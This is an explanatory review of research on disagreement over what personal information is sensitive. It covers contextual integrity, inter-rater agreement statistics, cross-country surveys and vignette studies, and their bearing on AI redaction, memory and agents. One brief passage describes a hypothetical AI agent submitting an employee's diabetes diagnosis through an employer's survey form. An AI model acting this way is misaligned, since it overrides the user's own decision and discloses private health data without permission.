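# Disagreement about what personal information is sensitive, and how AI systems decide what to protect

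## What "sensitive" means and how disagreement about it is measured

People disagree about which personal details are private, and the same person may judge a detail differently depending on who would receive it. AI systems now redact documents, remember what users tell them and write messages on their behalf, so they have to either protect each detail or not, even when people disagree about it. In *User Perceptions vs. Proxy LLM Judges*, Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) had a language model draft a message asking a group named Childcare Support Network for advice. The draft included the children's names. Three of the five people who judged it objected because they felt that sharing the names violated both general privacy expectations and their own wishes. The other two found the draft acceptable because they thought it included only details relevant to the request.

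The five could all have been careful and still disagreed because they meant different things by "private", pictured different readers, or wanted different things. A count of three against two does not distinguish between these explanations.

### Three meanings of the word

In law, "sensitive" mostly describes information that can hurt someone if it gets out, such as a diagnosis that could lead to someone losing a job. Ohm (2015), in *Sensitive Information*, surveyed dozens of laws and regulations to find what sets categories such as health, sex and finance apart, and concluded that their common feature is privacy harm to individuals.

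Other rules depend on whether information can identify someone, in which case lawyers call it personally identifiable information (PII). Schwartz and Solove point out in *The PII Problem* (2011) that privacy law has no uniform definition of PII, and that computer scientists can often link supposedly anonymous data back to a person, so the category has no fixed boundary.

People also consider information sensitive when they feel it is nobody else's business. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, mentions that people do not ask coworkers, even friends, about their salaries. A salary figure identifies no one, and a colleague who hears it may do no harm with it, but being asked still feels intrusive. Survey researchers get the same reaction when they ask about income.

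Information can easily be sensitive in one of these senses but not another. A phone number identifies its owner but seldom embarrasses anyone, while an anonymous account of a breakdown may be embarrassing but doesn't identify the person. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) partly separated these senses in *It's My Agent, Not Me* by preparing nine versions of each disclosure, combining three levels of detail with three levels of identifiability. They observe that someone may be happy to describe a friend's emotional struggle at length if the friend stays anonymous, or may name the friend but withhold the details.

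A sensitivity rating usually combines all of this into one number, a person's score for how private a type of data, a text or a disclosure is. Two raters may both give a text 4 out of 5 for unrelated reasons, or give it different scores because they are answering different questions. The children's first names, for example, are hardly secret and do little harm alone, but they identify the children to anyone who reads about the family's childcare problem.

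### Contextual integrity

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), Nissenbaum, a professor of information science at Cornell Tech, set out a theory under which none of the three meanings settles the matter alone. She was addressing surveillance in public places, which existing theories handled badly because many people object to cameras on the street even though a passer-by has no secret to protect. Her theory, contextual integrity, holds that a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of its social setting, such as healthcare, education or friendship. On this view, a patient who tells a doctor about a symptom gives up no privacy, because the information goes where it should.

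Five parameters describe a flow. *Analyzing Privacy Policies Using Contextual Integrity Annotations* (2018) gives the example of a person sharing data from a Fitbit fitness tracker with a doctor. The table gives the details of this example alongside those of the childcare message.

| Parameter | Fitness tracker | Childcare message |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The wearer | The person asking for advice |
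| Recipient | The wearer's doctor | Childcare Support Network |
| Data subject (the person whom the information is about) | The wearer | The children |
| Type of information | Heart rate and sleep | Names |
| Transmission principle (the terms on which it is passed on) | In confidence, for a check-up | To get advice |

If the same heart rate goes to an insurance company or an advertiser instead of the doctor, the wearer may call the flow a violation. The transmission principle is the least familiar of the five. Consent is the best-known example, and others include "in confidence", "required by law" and "sold". Nissenbaum uses the principle to explain the problem with street cameras. People on a street can see each other, but a passer-by can't see who is watching through a camera.

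Some disagreement arises because a description is incomplete, meaning it leaves out a parameter, and better wording could fix this. Nissenbaum cites two large vignette studies, which are surveys where people judge short invented situations whose details vary systematically. The results support the view that people interpret incomplete descriptions differently. If one rater took the childcare network to be a single counsellor bound to confidence, and another took it to be a forum full of strangers, they judged different flows even though they read the same draft.

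Five parameters may not be enough. The computer scientist Anupam Datta, who worked on formal versions of the theory, urged Nissenbaum to add a sixth for how the recipient uses the information, and by 2019 she was increasingly persuaded. Some flows also have no norm to judge them by. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, grant that there is no determinate answer to whether some flows are appropriate. An assistant that has read someone's entire mailbox probably produces many such flows, since people have had little time to form customs about what such a program may mention, and to whom.

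### Norms and preferences

A privacy norm is a shared expectation in a group or setting about what may be passed on to whom. A personal preference is what one individual accepts or refuses, and it can conflict with the norm. In the study by Guo and colleagues, one participant imagined that a friend's AI agent was telling a mutual friend about the participant's recent traumatic experience. Most people would consider that disclosure improper. The participant accepted general versions of it and rejected more detailed ones, so a system that followed the norm would have withheld something this person was willing to share.

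A patient with a contagious disease may want nobody told, but physicians in the United States must report certain diseases to public health authorities. In *Position*, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) use this case to argue that a survey of people's preferences does not establish a norm. On their reading of Nissenbaum's theory, a norm serves a collective good and may override what some individuals want. Nissenbaum judges a flow of information by whether it supports the purposes of its setting, which a majority vote does not show. Medical confidentiality passes this test because patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers other people's health as well as their own.

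The objection is valid within limits, but surveys are still useful. Engelmann and Nissenbaum note that privacy norms can describe common expectations, prescribe what ought to happen, or both. Asking what people in a setting expect gives decent evidence of common expectations. Asking "would you mind?" gives weaker evidence because it measures preferences, and the researcher has to infer expectations from them. Wu and colleagues asked their raters the two questions separately, which too few studies do.

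*Taste for Privacy* (2026) reviews research suggesting that privacy preferences may not be a stable trait of a person. If they aren't, even one user's preferences can be described only for a specific situation.

### Measuring agreement

The obvious measure of agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer, is misleading when one answer is common. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, by the medical statistician Martin Bland, gives a made-up example in which one observer says "no" to 80 of 100 items and a second says "no" to all of them without looking. They agree on 80% of the items, even though the second observer used no judgment.

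Cohen's kappa, a measure for two raters, corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond what chance would give and divides it by the most that this excess could be:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The observer who always says "no" gets a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

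An alpha of 1 also means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Alpha can be used more widely because it works with any number of raters and with missing answers, and it can count a disagreement between ratings of 1 and 5 as worse than one between ratings of 1 and 2.

Both are easy to calculate by hand for an example in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011). Two observers, Meg and Owen, sort ten items into 0 and 1, which can stand here for "not sensitive" and "sensitive".

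Meg gives a 1 to items 2 and 9, and Owen gives a 1 to items 1, 2, 3 and 6. All their other answers are 0. They differ on items 1, 3, 6 and 9, so observed disagreement is 4/10, or 0.4. The disagreement expected by chance is the probability that two answers drawn at random from all twenty (fourteen 0s and six 1s) differ, which is (2 × 14 × 6) / (20 × 19) = 0.442. Alpha is then 1 − 0.4/0.442, or about 0.095. Their 60 per cent agreement is barely better than chance because both mostly answer 0 and would often agree anyway.

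Kappa bases chance agreement on how often each rater uses each label. Meg labels 2 items in 10 "sensitive" and Owen labels 4 in 10. By chance, they would both say "sensitive" 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 of the time and both say "not sensitive" 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 of the time, a total of 0.56. Their observed agreement is 0.60, so kappa is (0.60 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.09. The two measures are nearly equal here, as they often are with two raters.

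Wu and colleagues treat an alpha below 0.67 as low and one of 0.8 or more as satisfactory. For kappa, Bland reproduces a scale on which 0.21 to 0.40 counts as "fair", and adds that what is good enough depends on the use. Kappa also falls when one category is rare. Under Bland's simple model, two raters who are each right 90% of the time reach a kappa of 0.64 if half the items are truly sensitive, but only about 0.25 if one in twenty is. Private details are rare in most ordinary documents, so a low kappa from a redaction exercise does not by itself mean the raters were poor.

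The model assumes, however, that each item has a true answer which a rater gets right or wrong, and this assumption fits privacy badly. Alpha comes from content analysis, where researchers want to know whether they can trust their coders' data, so they likewise treat low agreement as a fault to fix. With privacy ratings, low agreement may instead be a real finding about how people differ. One way to check is to ask the same people twice, and kappa can also measure how consistent their answers are. In Bland's real data, 94 schoolchildren said on two occasions whether they had ever smoked, and kappa was 0.80. If raters mostly repeat their earlier answers but still disagree with each other, carelessness is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

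Averages conceal all of this. Suppose five people rate two texts from 1 (not private) to 5 (very private):

- Text A: 3, 3, 3, 3, 3
- Text B: 1, 1, 3, 5, 5

Texts A and B both average 3, but a moderate level of protection suits everybody for text A and only one person in five for text B. A system that learns only the averages will treat the two texts alike.

Alpha does not fully make up for this loss. Calculated over both texts with squared distances between ratings, it is −0.125, slightly worse than chance, even though the raters agreed unanimously about text A. Alpha is positive only when ratings of the same text are closer together, on average, than ratings from the whole pool. Here the average squared gap is 4 between two ratings of the same text and 3.56 between any two of the ten ratings. Anyone who wants to know which texts divide people therefore needs the spread of ratings for each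 text as well as alpha for the whole set.

### Where an AI system has to decide

An AI system makes privacy judgments when it redacts text, answers questions about people, stores memories, and decides what to pass on while acting as an agent. These tasks differ in how much the system can know about the information flow.

A redaction tool often has to remove details from a document based on assumptions about who will read it. A system that answers questions about people has, or should have, information about who is asking. But many such systems look up documents before they reply, and *Contextual Integrity in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, warns that those documents may contain details about people other than the user. A system that stores memories cannot predict every conversation in which a saved remark might come up again. The review counts it as a violation when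 an assistant discloses something from earlier in a chat to a participant who joined later.

An AI agent is a language model that acts for a user with tools such as email, calendars and web forms, so it can send information out itself. In the review's example, an employee who has just been diagnosed with diabetes asks whether to mention it in their employer's wellness survey. A proper reply explains that disclosure is voluntary. An agent that drafts an answer containing the diagnosis and submits it through the employer's form has made the decision for the employee.

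In all four places, the system can make two kinds of error. Unwanted disclosure is sharing something the person concerned would have withheld, and needless withholding is holding back something they would have shared. Reducing one tends to increase the other. For example, a tool that deletes every name and date will disclose little, but it will also produce messages nobody can act on.

Both definitions depend on who "the person concerned" is. In the childcare case, that might be the person who asked for advice or the children themselves, and the five raters were standing in for them. If the raters were the people concerned, a draft with the names would be an unwanted disclosure for three of them, and a draft without the names might be needless withholding for the other two, if the advice were worse without them. Withholding is the safer mistake in a request for childcare advice, since the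 recipient can ask for a missing name and cannot unlearn one, but it is not safer when an assistant keeps a patient's medical condition from an ambulance crew.

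## Surveys of data types: similar rankings, different levels

Much of the evidence on which details people consider private comes from simple surveys. Respondents rate the sensitivity of each data type in a list, such as "home address" or "medical history". Researchers average the ratings for each item and compare the averages across items or between groups of people. The list gives only the type of information, which is one of the five parameters that describe a flow, so respondents have to imagine the recipient and the terms.

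Schomakers, Lidynia and colleagues deliberately left out context in *Internet users’ perceptions of information sensitivity*. They concede that one could ask whether sensitivity exists without context. But they argue that people who give out information online often don't know where it will end up, so judging its sensitivity without a specified recipient resembles the judgment they have to make in practice. A redaction tool is in a similar position because it also has to guess who will read the information.

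### One questionnaire in several countries

In 2014, Pew Research Center's *Public Perceptions of Privacy and Security in the Post-Snowden Era* asked US adults to rate types of personal information on a four-point scale from "very sensitive" to "not at all sensitive". Respondents most often chose "very sensitive" for the social security number (90%), which American banks, employers and agencies use to identify people, followed by health and medicines (55%), the content of phone conversations (54%) and location over time (50%). They chose it least often for media tastes (9%) and basic purchasing habits (8%).

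The comparisons between countries start with *Information Sensitivity and Willingness to Provide Continua* (Markos, Milne and Peltier, 2017), which surveyed consumers in the United States and Brazil about 42 items. Brazilians rated most of the items as less sensitive than Americans did, but the order was similar in both countries. Markos and colleagues proposed that people everywhere might roughly agree on which items are more sensitive than others. Three other teams later reused much of their list.

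In February 2018, Schomakers and colleagues asked 592 German internet users to rate 40 data types from 1 to 6 in answer to the question "How sensitive are the following data types to you?" They shuffled the items for each respondent and converted the results to the ten-point scale of the earlier study. Passwords had the highest average at 9.26, followed by financial account numbers at 9.22, and the name of a pet had the lowest at 2.96.

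Almotairi and Bataineh (2020), in *Perception of Information Sensitivity for Internet Users in Saudi Arabia*, collected ratings of 35 items from 508 people. Passwords were again rated the most sensitive (9.64) and pets the least (2.4). Two-thirds of the respondents were men and 84% had a university degree, so the averages describe educated Saudi men better than the country as a whole.

In *An Investigation into the Sensitivity of Personal Information and Implications for Disclosure*, Belen-Saglam, Nurse and Hodges recruited a UK sample that matched the population by age, sex and ethnicity, and kept 491 responses. Passwords got the highest possible sensitivity rating from 92% of respondents, bank account credentials from 87% and credit card numbers from 83%. Hair colour, gender and height, which are usually visible to anyone who meets a person, ranked lowest.

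The table shows where selected items fall in each country. For the first four countries, Almotairi and Bataineh rescaled each country's averages so that its lowest item scored 0 and its highest 10, then divided the range into three bands. The British column comes from a separate analysis that sorted the items into four groups.

| Item | US | Brazil | Germany | Saudi Arabia | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
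| Passwords | High | High | High | High | Very high |
| Financial account | High | High | High | High | Very high |
| Medical history | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Police and court records | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Home address | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Income | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Private phone number | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High |
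| Mother's maiden name | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Political affiliation | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Religion | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |

(The British list has slightly different wording for some items, such as "medical diagnosis" for medical history and "criminal records" for police and court records.)

Belen-Saglam and colleagues conclude that British people regard some items, including income and home address, as more sensitive than people in the other countries do. The evidence for this is weak because the British study used a different list of items and a different number of groups from the other studies, and both affect which group an item falls into.

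### How far the rankings agree

These surveys usually measure the similarity between two countries with a correlation (r), which is close to 1 when the items that score high in one country also score high in the other. Schomakers and colleagues report 0.91 between Germany and the United States, 0.87 between Germany and Brazil, and 0.89 between the United States and Brazil. Almotairi and Bataineh compared Saudi Arabia with the same three countries and found 0.93 for Germany, but only 0.79 for the United States and 0.78 for Brazil.

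A correlation doesn't measure differences in overall level, so r would stay the same if every Brazilian average dropped by two points. The levels do differ, with an average over all items of 6.95 in the United States, 6.68 in Germany and 5.55 in Brazil. The gap between Germany and the United States is small and varies with the sensitivity of the items. Germans rated items of medium sensitivity slightly higher than Americans did (7.06 against 7.00) and the least sensitive items clearly lower (4.68 against 5.50).

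Differences in how countries use the data explain some of the larger gaps. Americans gave the social security number 9.40, the highest rating of any item, while it rated 7.94 and ranked eighth in Germany, where it matters much less. A mother's maiden name averaged 7.17 in the United States, 5.02 in Germany and 4.1 in Saudi Arabia. Other differences have no obvious explanation. Germans rated a private phone number 7.6, one point above Americans, and Saudis rated it 5.2.

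These correlations are high partly because the lists include extremes. Hardly anyone thinks a pet's name is more private than a password, and agreement about such items raises r even if countries disagree about the items in between. Comparing bands is a stricter test. Of the 29 items common to the United States, Brazil, Germany and Saudi Arabia, only 14 are in the same band in all four countries. Brazil's generally lower scores cannot explain the other 15, because each country's scores were rescaled to the same range before banding. Two of the 15, medical history and police and court records, are in the low band in one country and the high band in another.

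Researchers had also removed some of the most divisive items from the lists. Schomakers and colleagues dropped items that their German focus groups did not understand or that had a different significance in Germany, such as the driver's licence number, which Germans do not use as identification. Almotairi and Bataineh left out sexual preference and alcohol consumption because Saudi society treats the behaviour involved as criminal. That was understandable, but Saudi answers might have differed most from the others on these items. The correlation of 0.93 with Germany therefore covers only the items that researchers could ask about in both countries.

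The apparent consensus is weakest on health information. It came second in the Pew survey, but *Exploring Personal Data Sensitivity* (Alaimi, Govind and Halaweh, 2021) found that respondents in the United Arab Emirates largely considered medical history not sensitive, although they did want to keep financial data to themselves.

The evidence on levels is even weaker. Schomakers and colleagues compared their own averages with published ones but did not test whether the differences were statistically significant. People in one country may also be more inclined to choose the top of a scale than people in another. A rating of 7 in Germany and 6 in Brazil could then express the same feeling, and there would be no way to tell from the ratings alone.

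### Prices instead of ratings

Economists avoid rating scales by offering people choices. Suppose a respondent chooses between two otherwise identical bank accounts. The first pays $2 a month and lets the bank share the account balance, while the second pays nothing and keeps the balance private. One choice reveals little, but after many choices with different payments and different data, a statistical model can estimate how much weight people give to each kind of privacy and to each dollar. Dividing the privacy weight by the dollar weight gives a price. If keeping location private has a weight of 0.6 and a dollar a month has a weight of 0.5, the average person would need $1.20 a month to give up that privacy.

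Prince and Wallsten (2020), in *How Much is Privacy Worth Around the World and Across Platforms?*, used this method in the United States, Germany, Mexico, Brazil, Colombia and Argentina. They commissioned 15,600 completed questionnaires, each with ten choices. On average across the six countries, after adjusting for the cost of living, people wanted $8.44 a month to let a company share their bank balance, $7.56 for their fingerprint, $6.05 for their text messages and $1.82 for their location. They wanted almost nothing to receive advertisements, and Colombians would have paid to get them. Some respondents first read a statement about the benefits of sharing data with advertisers, but this made little difference to the prices, which suggests the answers were not especially easy to sway.

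A second round in 2022 covered seven countries. The Technology Policy Institute's *Citizens Around the World Have Similar Data Privacy Preferences, At Least Relatively* combines it with the first round, for a total of twelve countries. For each survey, the institute calculated the correlation between prices in each pair of countries. About 97% of these correlations were positive, and they were typically near 1.

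The institute also calculated Kendall's W, a measure of how well several rankings agree. A value of 1 means that all the rankings are identical, and 0 means that they have nothing in common. To calculate it, one adds up the ranks that each item received, finds how far each sum lies from the average sum, and squares and adds these distances to get S. With m rankings of n items,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

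In the survey about mobile phone carriers, for example, Prince and Wallsten describe a strikingly similar order across countries, with the highest price for contacts, followed by browsing history, location and advertisements. If all six countries had this order, the sums of ranks would be 6, 12, 18 and 24. Their average is 15, so S is 81 + 9 + 9 + 81 = 180, and W is (12 × 180) / (36 × 60) = 1. If one country swapped contacts and browsing history, the sums would be 7, 11, 18 and 24, and W would fall to 0.94. If three countries had the reverse order of the other three, every sum would be 15 and W would be 0.

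The institute reads its values of W as confirming that the rankings are similar. These values are good evidence of a common order, partly because they come from different countries and a different method. But each of these surveys covered only a handful of data types, and a near-perfect correlation is easier to get by chance with five items than with 29. W, like r, also does not measure levels, so people in one country could demand ten times as much money for every data type without changing it.

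The prices do differ a lot between countries. Germans wanted $15.43 a month to share their bank balance, and Americans wanted $4.99. Germany's lead comes mostly from financial data, though, and people in several other countries asked for more than Germans did to share their fingerprints. Ratings and prices also rank the countries differently. Americans rated most kinds of data as more sensitive than Brazilians did, but Brazilians wanted $9.96 to share their bank balance, about twice the American price. This may be because a price depends on how much people value the payment as well as their privacy. Comparisons of how much people in different countries care about privacy depend on how the researchers asked.

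Rankings from different countries agree closely when people answer the same question, but the ranking can change with how the question is asked. In the choice survey about phone carriers, browsing history had a higher price than location, but in the Pew survey, 50% of Americans called their location very sensitive and only 27% said so about the websites they had visited. The position of health data also varies. The Technology Policy Institute found that people did not seem to value the privacy of health data above that of other types.

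*Do People Around the World Care Where Their Data Are Stored?* (Prince and Wallsten, 2023) also used the 2022 surveys, comparing data sharing only within the respondent's own country with sharing abroad as well. The extra payment people wanted for sharing abroad was statistically different from zero in only 22 of 175 combinations of country, service and data type. Chance alone would produce about nine at the usual 5% threshold. Most of the 22 involved data that people already guarded closely, such as bank balances and facial images.

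All these surveys are several years old, and their figures are best read as a record of attitudes at the time. People rate an item partly by what someone could do with it, and the possible uses change. In the six-country study, people wanted nearly twice as much money for their fingerprint as for their voiceprint, the data a computer uses to recognise a voice. Since then, cloning a voice from a short recording has become cheap and easy, so the gap may well be smaller today, or even reversed.

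### Why agreement between countries is not agreement between people

The correlations compare averages over hundreds of people, and averaging removes most of the disagreement between individuals. They therefore don't show that people broadly agree about privacy or that a system could simply follow the common ranking.

For example, suppose that in each of two countries, 60% of people consider health more private than politics and 40% think the opposite, all with equal conviction. Both national averages put health first, so the two countries' rankings are identical. Yet two people picked at random will disagree about the order 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4).

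The effect is very strong in samples of the usual size. Treat each rating as the sum of two parts: how sensitive people in general find the item, and a personal deviation that is independent from one rater to the next. Let s be the variance of the first part and d the variance of the second. Then

correlation between two people = s / (s + d)

correlation between the averages of two groups of n people = s / (s + d/n)

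If d is nine times s, two people's ratings correlate at only 0.10, so one person's answers predict very little about the other's. But the averages of two groups of 500 correlate at 1 / (1 + 9/500), or 0.98. Average ratings from two countries can therefore show a near-perfect match despite almost any amount of disagreement within each country.

By the same formula, if people everywhere shared one underlying ranking, samples of about 500 should produce correlations close to 1 even when individuals differ this much. The Saudi correlations of 0.78 with Brazil and 0.79 with the United States are well below that, so individual variation alone can't explain them. The cause could be a real difference in norms, the translation or the unusual Saudi sample.

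Few of these studies report the full distribution of answers, but Pew Research Center does for several items. The last column below, calculated from Pew's percentages, shows the chance that two randomly selected Americans gave different answers, excluding people who didn't answer.

| Item | Very sensitive | Somewhat | Not too | Not at all | Chance that two people differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
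| Social security number | 90% | 5% | 2% | 1% | 15% |
| Health and medicines | 55% | 26% | 12% | 5% | 60% |
| Phone conversations | 54% | 27% | 13% | 4% | 60% |
| Location over time | 50% | 32% | 11% | 5% | 62% |
| Relationship history | 40% | 31% | 14% | 12% | 69% |

If people had picked one of the four answers at random, the chance of two people giving different answers would be 75%. Relationship history comes close to that, partly because the question did not specify whether it meant friends, partners or colleagues, so respondents may have been rating different things. Some of the other differences are only between "very" and "somewhat" sensitive, which may not matter much to a system deciding whether to share something. Still, 17% of Americans put their health in one of the two lower categories, and a rule based on the majority would withhold more than those people consider necessary.

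In their six-country study, Prince and Wallsten also estimated how much the value people place on each kind of privacy varies within a country, relative to the country's average. This variation was similar in all six countries, except that Germans often differed less from one another. A country where people value privacy more on average therefore does not necessarily have more disagreement about its value.

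Differences in people's characteristics and attitudes do not explain much of the disagreement. Schomakers and colleagues tried to predict their respondents' ratings from age, gender, education, trust in institutions, willingness to take risks and general concern for privacy. Together these explained between 17% and 26% of the variation. General concern for privacy had by far the clearest effect, and gender made no significant difference.

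Elsewhere, gender matters, but not always in the same direction. Prince and Wallsten found that women put a higher price on privacy than men for every data type, service and country. In the Pew survey, men were more likely than women to call their phone conversations very sensitive (59% against 50%). British women rated income, weight and criminal records as more sensitive than British men did, and smoking habits and number of children as less sensitive.

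Income is no more reliable as a predictor. Richer Americans rated nearly everything in the Pew survey as more sensitive, but Technology Policy Institute's *Privacy Preferences Differ by Gender and Age, But Not by Income* reports no consistent difference in prices across income groups. One of the largest gaps in the Pew survey was between education levels, with 52% of college graduates calling their relationship history very sensitive, against 29% of people who had not attended college. Still, almost half of the graduates did not call it very sensitive.

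People also give different reasons for their ratings. Before showing any list of data types, Belen-Saglam and colleagues asked their British respondents what makes some information more sensitive than other information, and sorted the replies by theme. Fraud came up in 69 responses and embarrassment in 31. Others mentioned harm to relatives and friends, or details that are hard to change, such as a home address. Twenty responses were about who receives the information, and 17 were about whether it was relevant to the request. A list of data types cannot show either of these.

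## How the situation changes the answer

Martin and Nissenbaum (2016) argue in *Measuring Privacy* that people adjust their behaviour to the details of each situation, which general survey questions leave out. A person who objects to "companies collecting health data" can therefore tell a pharmacist which medicines they take without contradicting themselves. Martin and Nissenbaum are replying to sceptics who note that people tell survey researchers they care about privacy, then hand their data to shops, apps and social networks. The sceptics call this the "privacy paradox" and conclude that people do not care very much about privacy.

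### How a vignette study isolates one detail

Vignette studies supply the missing details. In a 2025 lecture, Nissenbaum gave a template for the questions: is it acceptable for this sender to share this information about this person with this recipient, on these terms? In her example, a professor tells the department chair about a student's poor attendance without the student's consent. Respondents can answer on a scale from −100 to +100.

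A computer fills in each detail at random, so every respondent sees a different mixture. Suppose a study about a medical test result varies only the recipient and consent, and the average ratings are these (invented) numbers:

| Recipient | Patient consented | Patient did not consent |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 80 | 40 |
| Employer | 10 | −50 |

Ratings average 60 for vignettes where the recipient is a doctor and −20 where it is an employer, a difference of 80 points. They average 45 with consent and −5 without it, a difference of 50 points. Consent raises the rating more for an employer (60 points) than for a doctor (40 points), which statisticians call an interaction.

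Researchers can separate the effect of each detail because the details are drawn at random, independently of one another. If every vignette about an employer also lacked consent, it would be unclear whether respondents disliked the employer or the lack of consent. Each person also rates several vignettes, so researchers can estimate a separate baseline for people who give everything a low score. In a survey on mobile privacy, for example, Martin reports 77,480 ratings from 1,915 people, about 40 each.

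The method is limited because people judge invented situations and may behave differently in real ones, and because researchers can only find effects of the details they chose to vary.

### Sorting people instead of situations

An older approach explains disagreement by sorting people into types. The privacy scholar Alan Westin divided the public into "fundamentalists", "pragmatists" and the "unconcerned". *Privacy Perceptions* (Kafalı, 2017) explains that people are classified by whether they agree with three statements, roughly that consumers have lost control over their information, that most businesses handle it properly, and that existing laws protect it well enough. Fundamentalists agree with the first and disagree with the other two. The unconcerned give the opposite answers, and everyone else is a pragmatist.

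Three agree-or-disagree answers can form eight patterns, and six of them make someone a pragmatist. If people answered by tossing a coin, 75% would be pragmatists. None of the statements is about weighing drawbacks against benefits, although the name suggests a person who does so. For example, a respondent who trusts businesses and thinks the laws are too weak becomes a pragmatist by default.

Earlier researchers also failed to establish a robust correlation between the groups and people's actual or intended behaviour, as Woodruff, Pihur and colleagues (2014) note in *Would a Privacy Fundamentalist Sell Their DNA for $1000*. Niskanen Center's *Against Privacy Fundamentalism in the United States* defends the index as a useful tool for understanding the public debate, since people rank privacy differently against other things they value. It may be useful for that, but an index can summarise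 political opinion without predicting whether someone will accept a particular disclosure.

Martin and Nissenbaum tested Westin's groups and sensitivity ratings together. They repeated key parts of the older surveys on both, then asked 569 respondents to rate how well a series of vignettes met their privacy expectations. The vignettes systematically varied who received the data and how the recipient used it.

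Both details strongly influenced how people judged the sharing of "sensitive" information. Which of Westin's three groups a respondent belonged to mattered much less. Even the unconcerned group rated the vignettes, on average, as failing to meet their expectations, and all three groups largely agreed on what violates privacy.

The result matters for policy because Westin's groups had lent support to "notice and choice", in which companies explain what they do with data and each consumer accepts or refuses. This approach makes sense if consumers want very different things. Martin and Nissenbaum conclude that consumers largely agree on which uses are inappropriate, so regulators have less reason to leave the matter to individual choice.

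Their study is good evidence that Westin's groups are a poor guide to particular judgments, but weaker evidence that individuals agree, because three groups can have similar averages while the members of each differ widely. The measured importance of context also depends on which situations the researchers include. Context will explain much of the variation in judgments if the vignettes range from harmless to outrageous, but most of the variation will be between people if the vignettes are all alike. There is therefore no general answer to whether the person or the situation matters more.

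### Which details matter

In a survey published by Google, *Sensitivity of Personal Data Items in Different Online Contexts*, 1,200 people representative of the UK's online population judged how sensitive it was to give particular data to online shops, social networks and search engines. They seldom rated data as sensitive if the service needed it to work. A shop needs the customer's address to deliver a parcel, but a search engine can answer most questions without it. Some of the British respondents surveyed by Belen-Saglam and colleagues also mentioned relevance.

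People in the same survey generally considered data that a service collects passively to be more sensitive than data they enter themselves. Google has an interest in how the public sees data collection, but this finding is unfavorable to a company that records searches and clicks.

Gerdon (2024), in *Attitudes on Data Use for Public Benefit*, asked respondents in Germany, Spain and the UK whether researchers and public agencies should be able to use personal data for research or planning. The survey had 1,682 respondents in December 2022 and 1,795 in May 2023, and 1,110 people took part both times.

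One vignette describes a digital patient record. University researchers could use the information in it to study diseases, without the patient's name or address, but only if the patient agrees. Gerdon varied three details:

- The data were about health, smartphone location, household energy use or social media activity.
- The recipient was a university researcher, a researcher at an internet company or a public agency.
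- The recipient needed the person's agreement (opt-in), or could go ahead unless the person refused (opt-out), or needed approval from an independent ethics committee as well as respecting refusals.

These make 36 combinations. Gerdon used 33, dropping the three in which a public agency uses social media data, because they might have seemed too intrusive. Each person rated four vignettes, one for each type of data, on a seven-point scale.

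The type of data had the strongest effect. Respondents found the use of health data most acceptable, though energy data scored about the same in the UK. This is surprising because health ranks high on most lists of sensitive data, and Gerdon's respondents were less willing to accept the use of data they considered sensitive. They probably accepted the use of health data because studying diseases is an obviously good use of health records. But Gerdon changed the purpose along with the data type to keep the vignettes plausible, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Gerdon acknowledges that this may have made the effect of data type look stronger.

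The effect of the recipient depended on the country. Germans and Spaniards slightly preferred university researchers to company researchers. Respondents outside Spain did not prefer public agencies to either.

People rated opt-in and opt-out similarly. They rated the ethics committee option slightly lower than opt-in, even though it included a right to refuse. That option also placed the information in a national data centre, which may have lowered its rating.

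Average ratings changed little between the two rounds, but ratings for some combinations did change. In the UK, for example, company use of health data became less acceptable, while university use became more acceptable.

### Small effects among ChatGPT users

For *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States. Each participant read 30 short scenarios in which someone else received their ChatGPT conversations. They rated on a 100-point scale how appropriate this was and how much it would concern them. The scenarios varied in the recipient, the recipient's country, the purpose, which conversations were involved, consent, anonymity, and whether personally identifying information had been removed.

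The average rating was 37.6 for appropriateness and 67.3 for concern. The table shows how far selected changes moved the ratings, in points.

| Change to the vignette | Appropriateness | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| User not informed, instead of asked for consent | −4.15 | +2.42 |
| User informed, instead of asked for consent | −0.37 | +0.23 |
| Identifying information left in | −2.03 | +2.33 |
| Conversations not anonymised | −1.36 | +1.12 |
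| Big tech company, instead of a hospital | +1.28 | +0.18 |
| Advertising, instead of improving users' experience with AI | −0.71 | +0.08 |
| Health conversations only, instead of all conversations | −0.44 | +1.26 |

Only three changes had a statistically significant effect on appropriateness: not informing the user, leaving in identifying information and not anonymising the conversations. Tran and colleagues had expected more concern about insurers, big tech companies and foreign recipients, but found no significant effect of recipient, country, purpose or type of conversation.

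Even the significant effects are small. The appropriateness ratings had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 31.3 points, and the largest effect is about an eighth of that. If each option came up equally often, consent, identifying information and anonymity together account for roughly half a per cent of the variance in the ratings, as estimated from the table. Consent contributes about 3.5, identifying information 1.0 and anonymity 0.5, out of a total of about 980 (31.3²).

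Safeguards did not make sharing popular either. The estimated rating was only 41.4 when a US hospital received all of a user's conversations to improve people's experience with AI, with consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying information.

Tran and colleagues suggest that users may object to any sharing of their chats, whoever receives them. There are at least two other possible reasons why the study found no effect of the recipient. One is that opposite preferences cancelled out, because the statistical model estimated a single effect for everyone. If half the users rated the hospital ten points higher than the tech company and the other half rated it ten points lower, the estimate would be zero, even though the recipient mattered to everyone.

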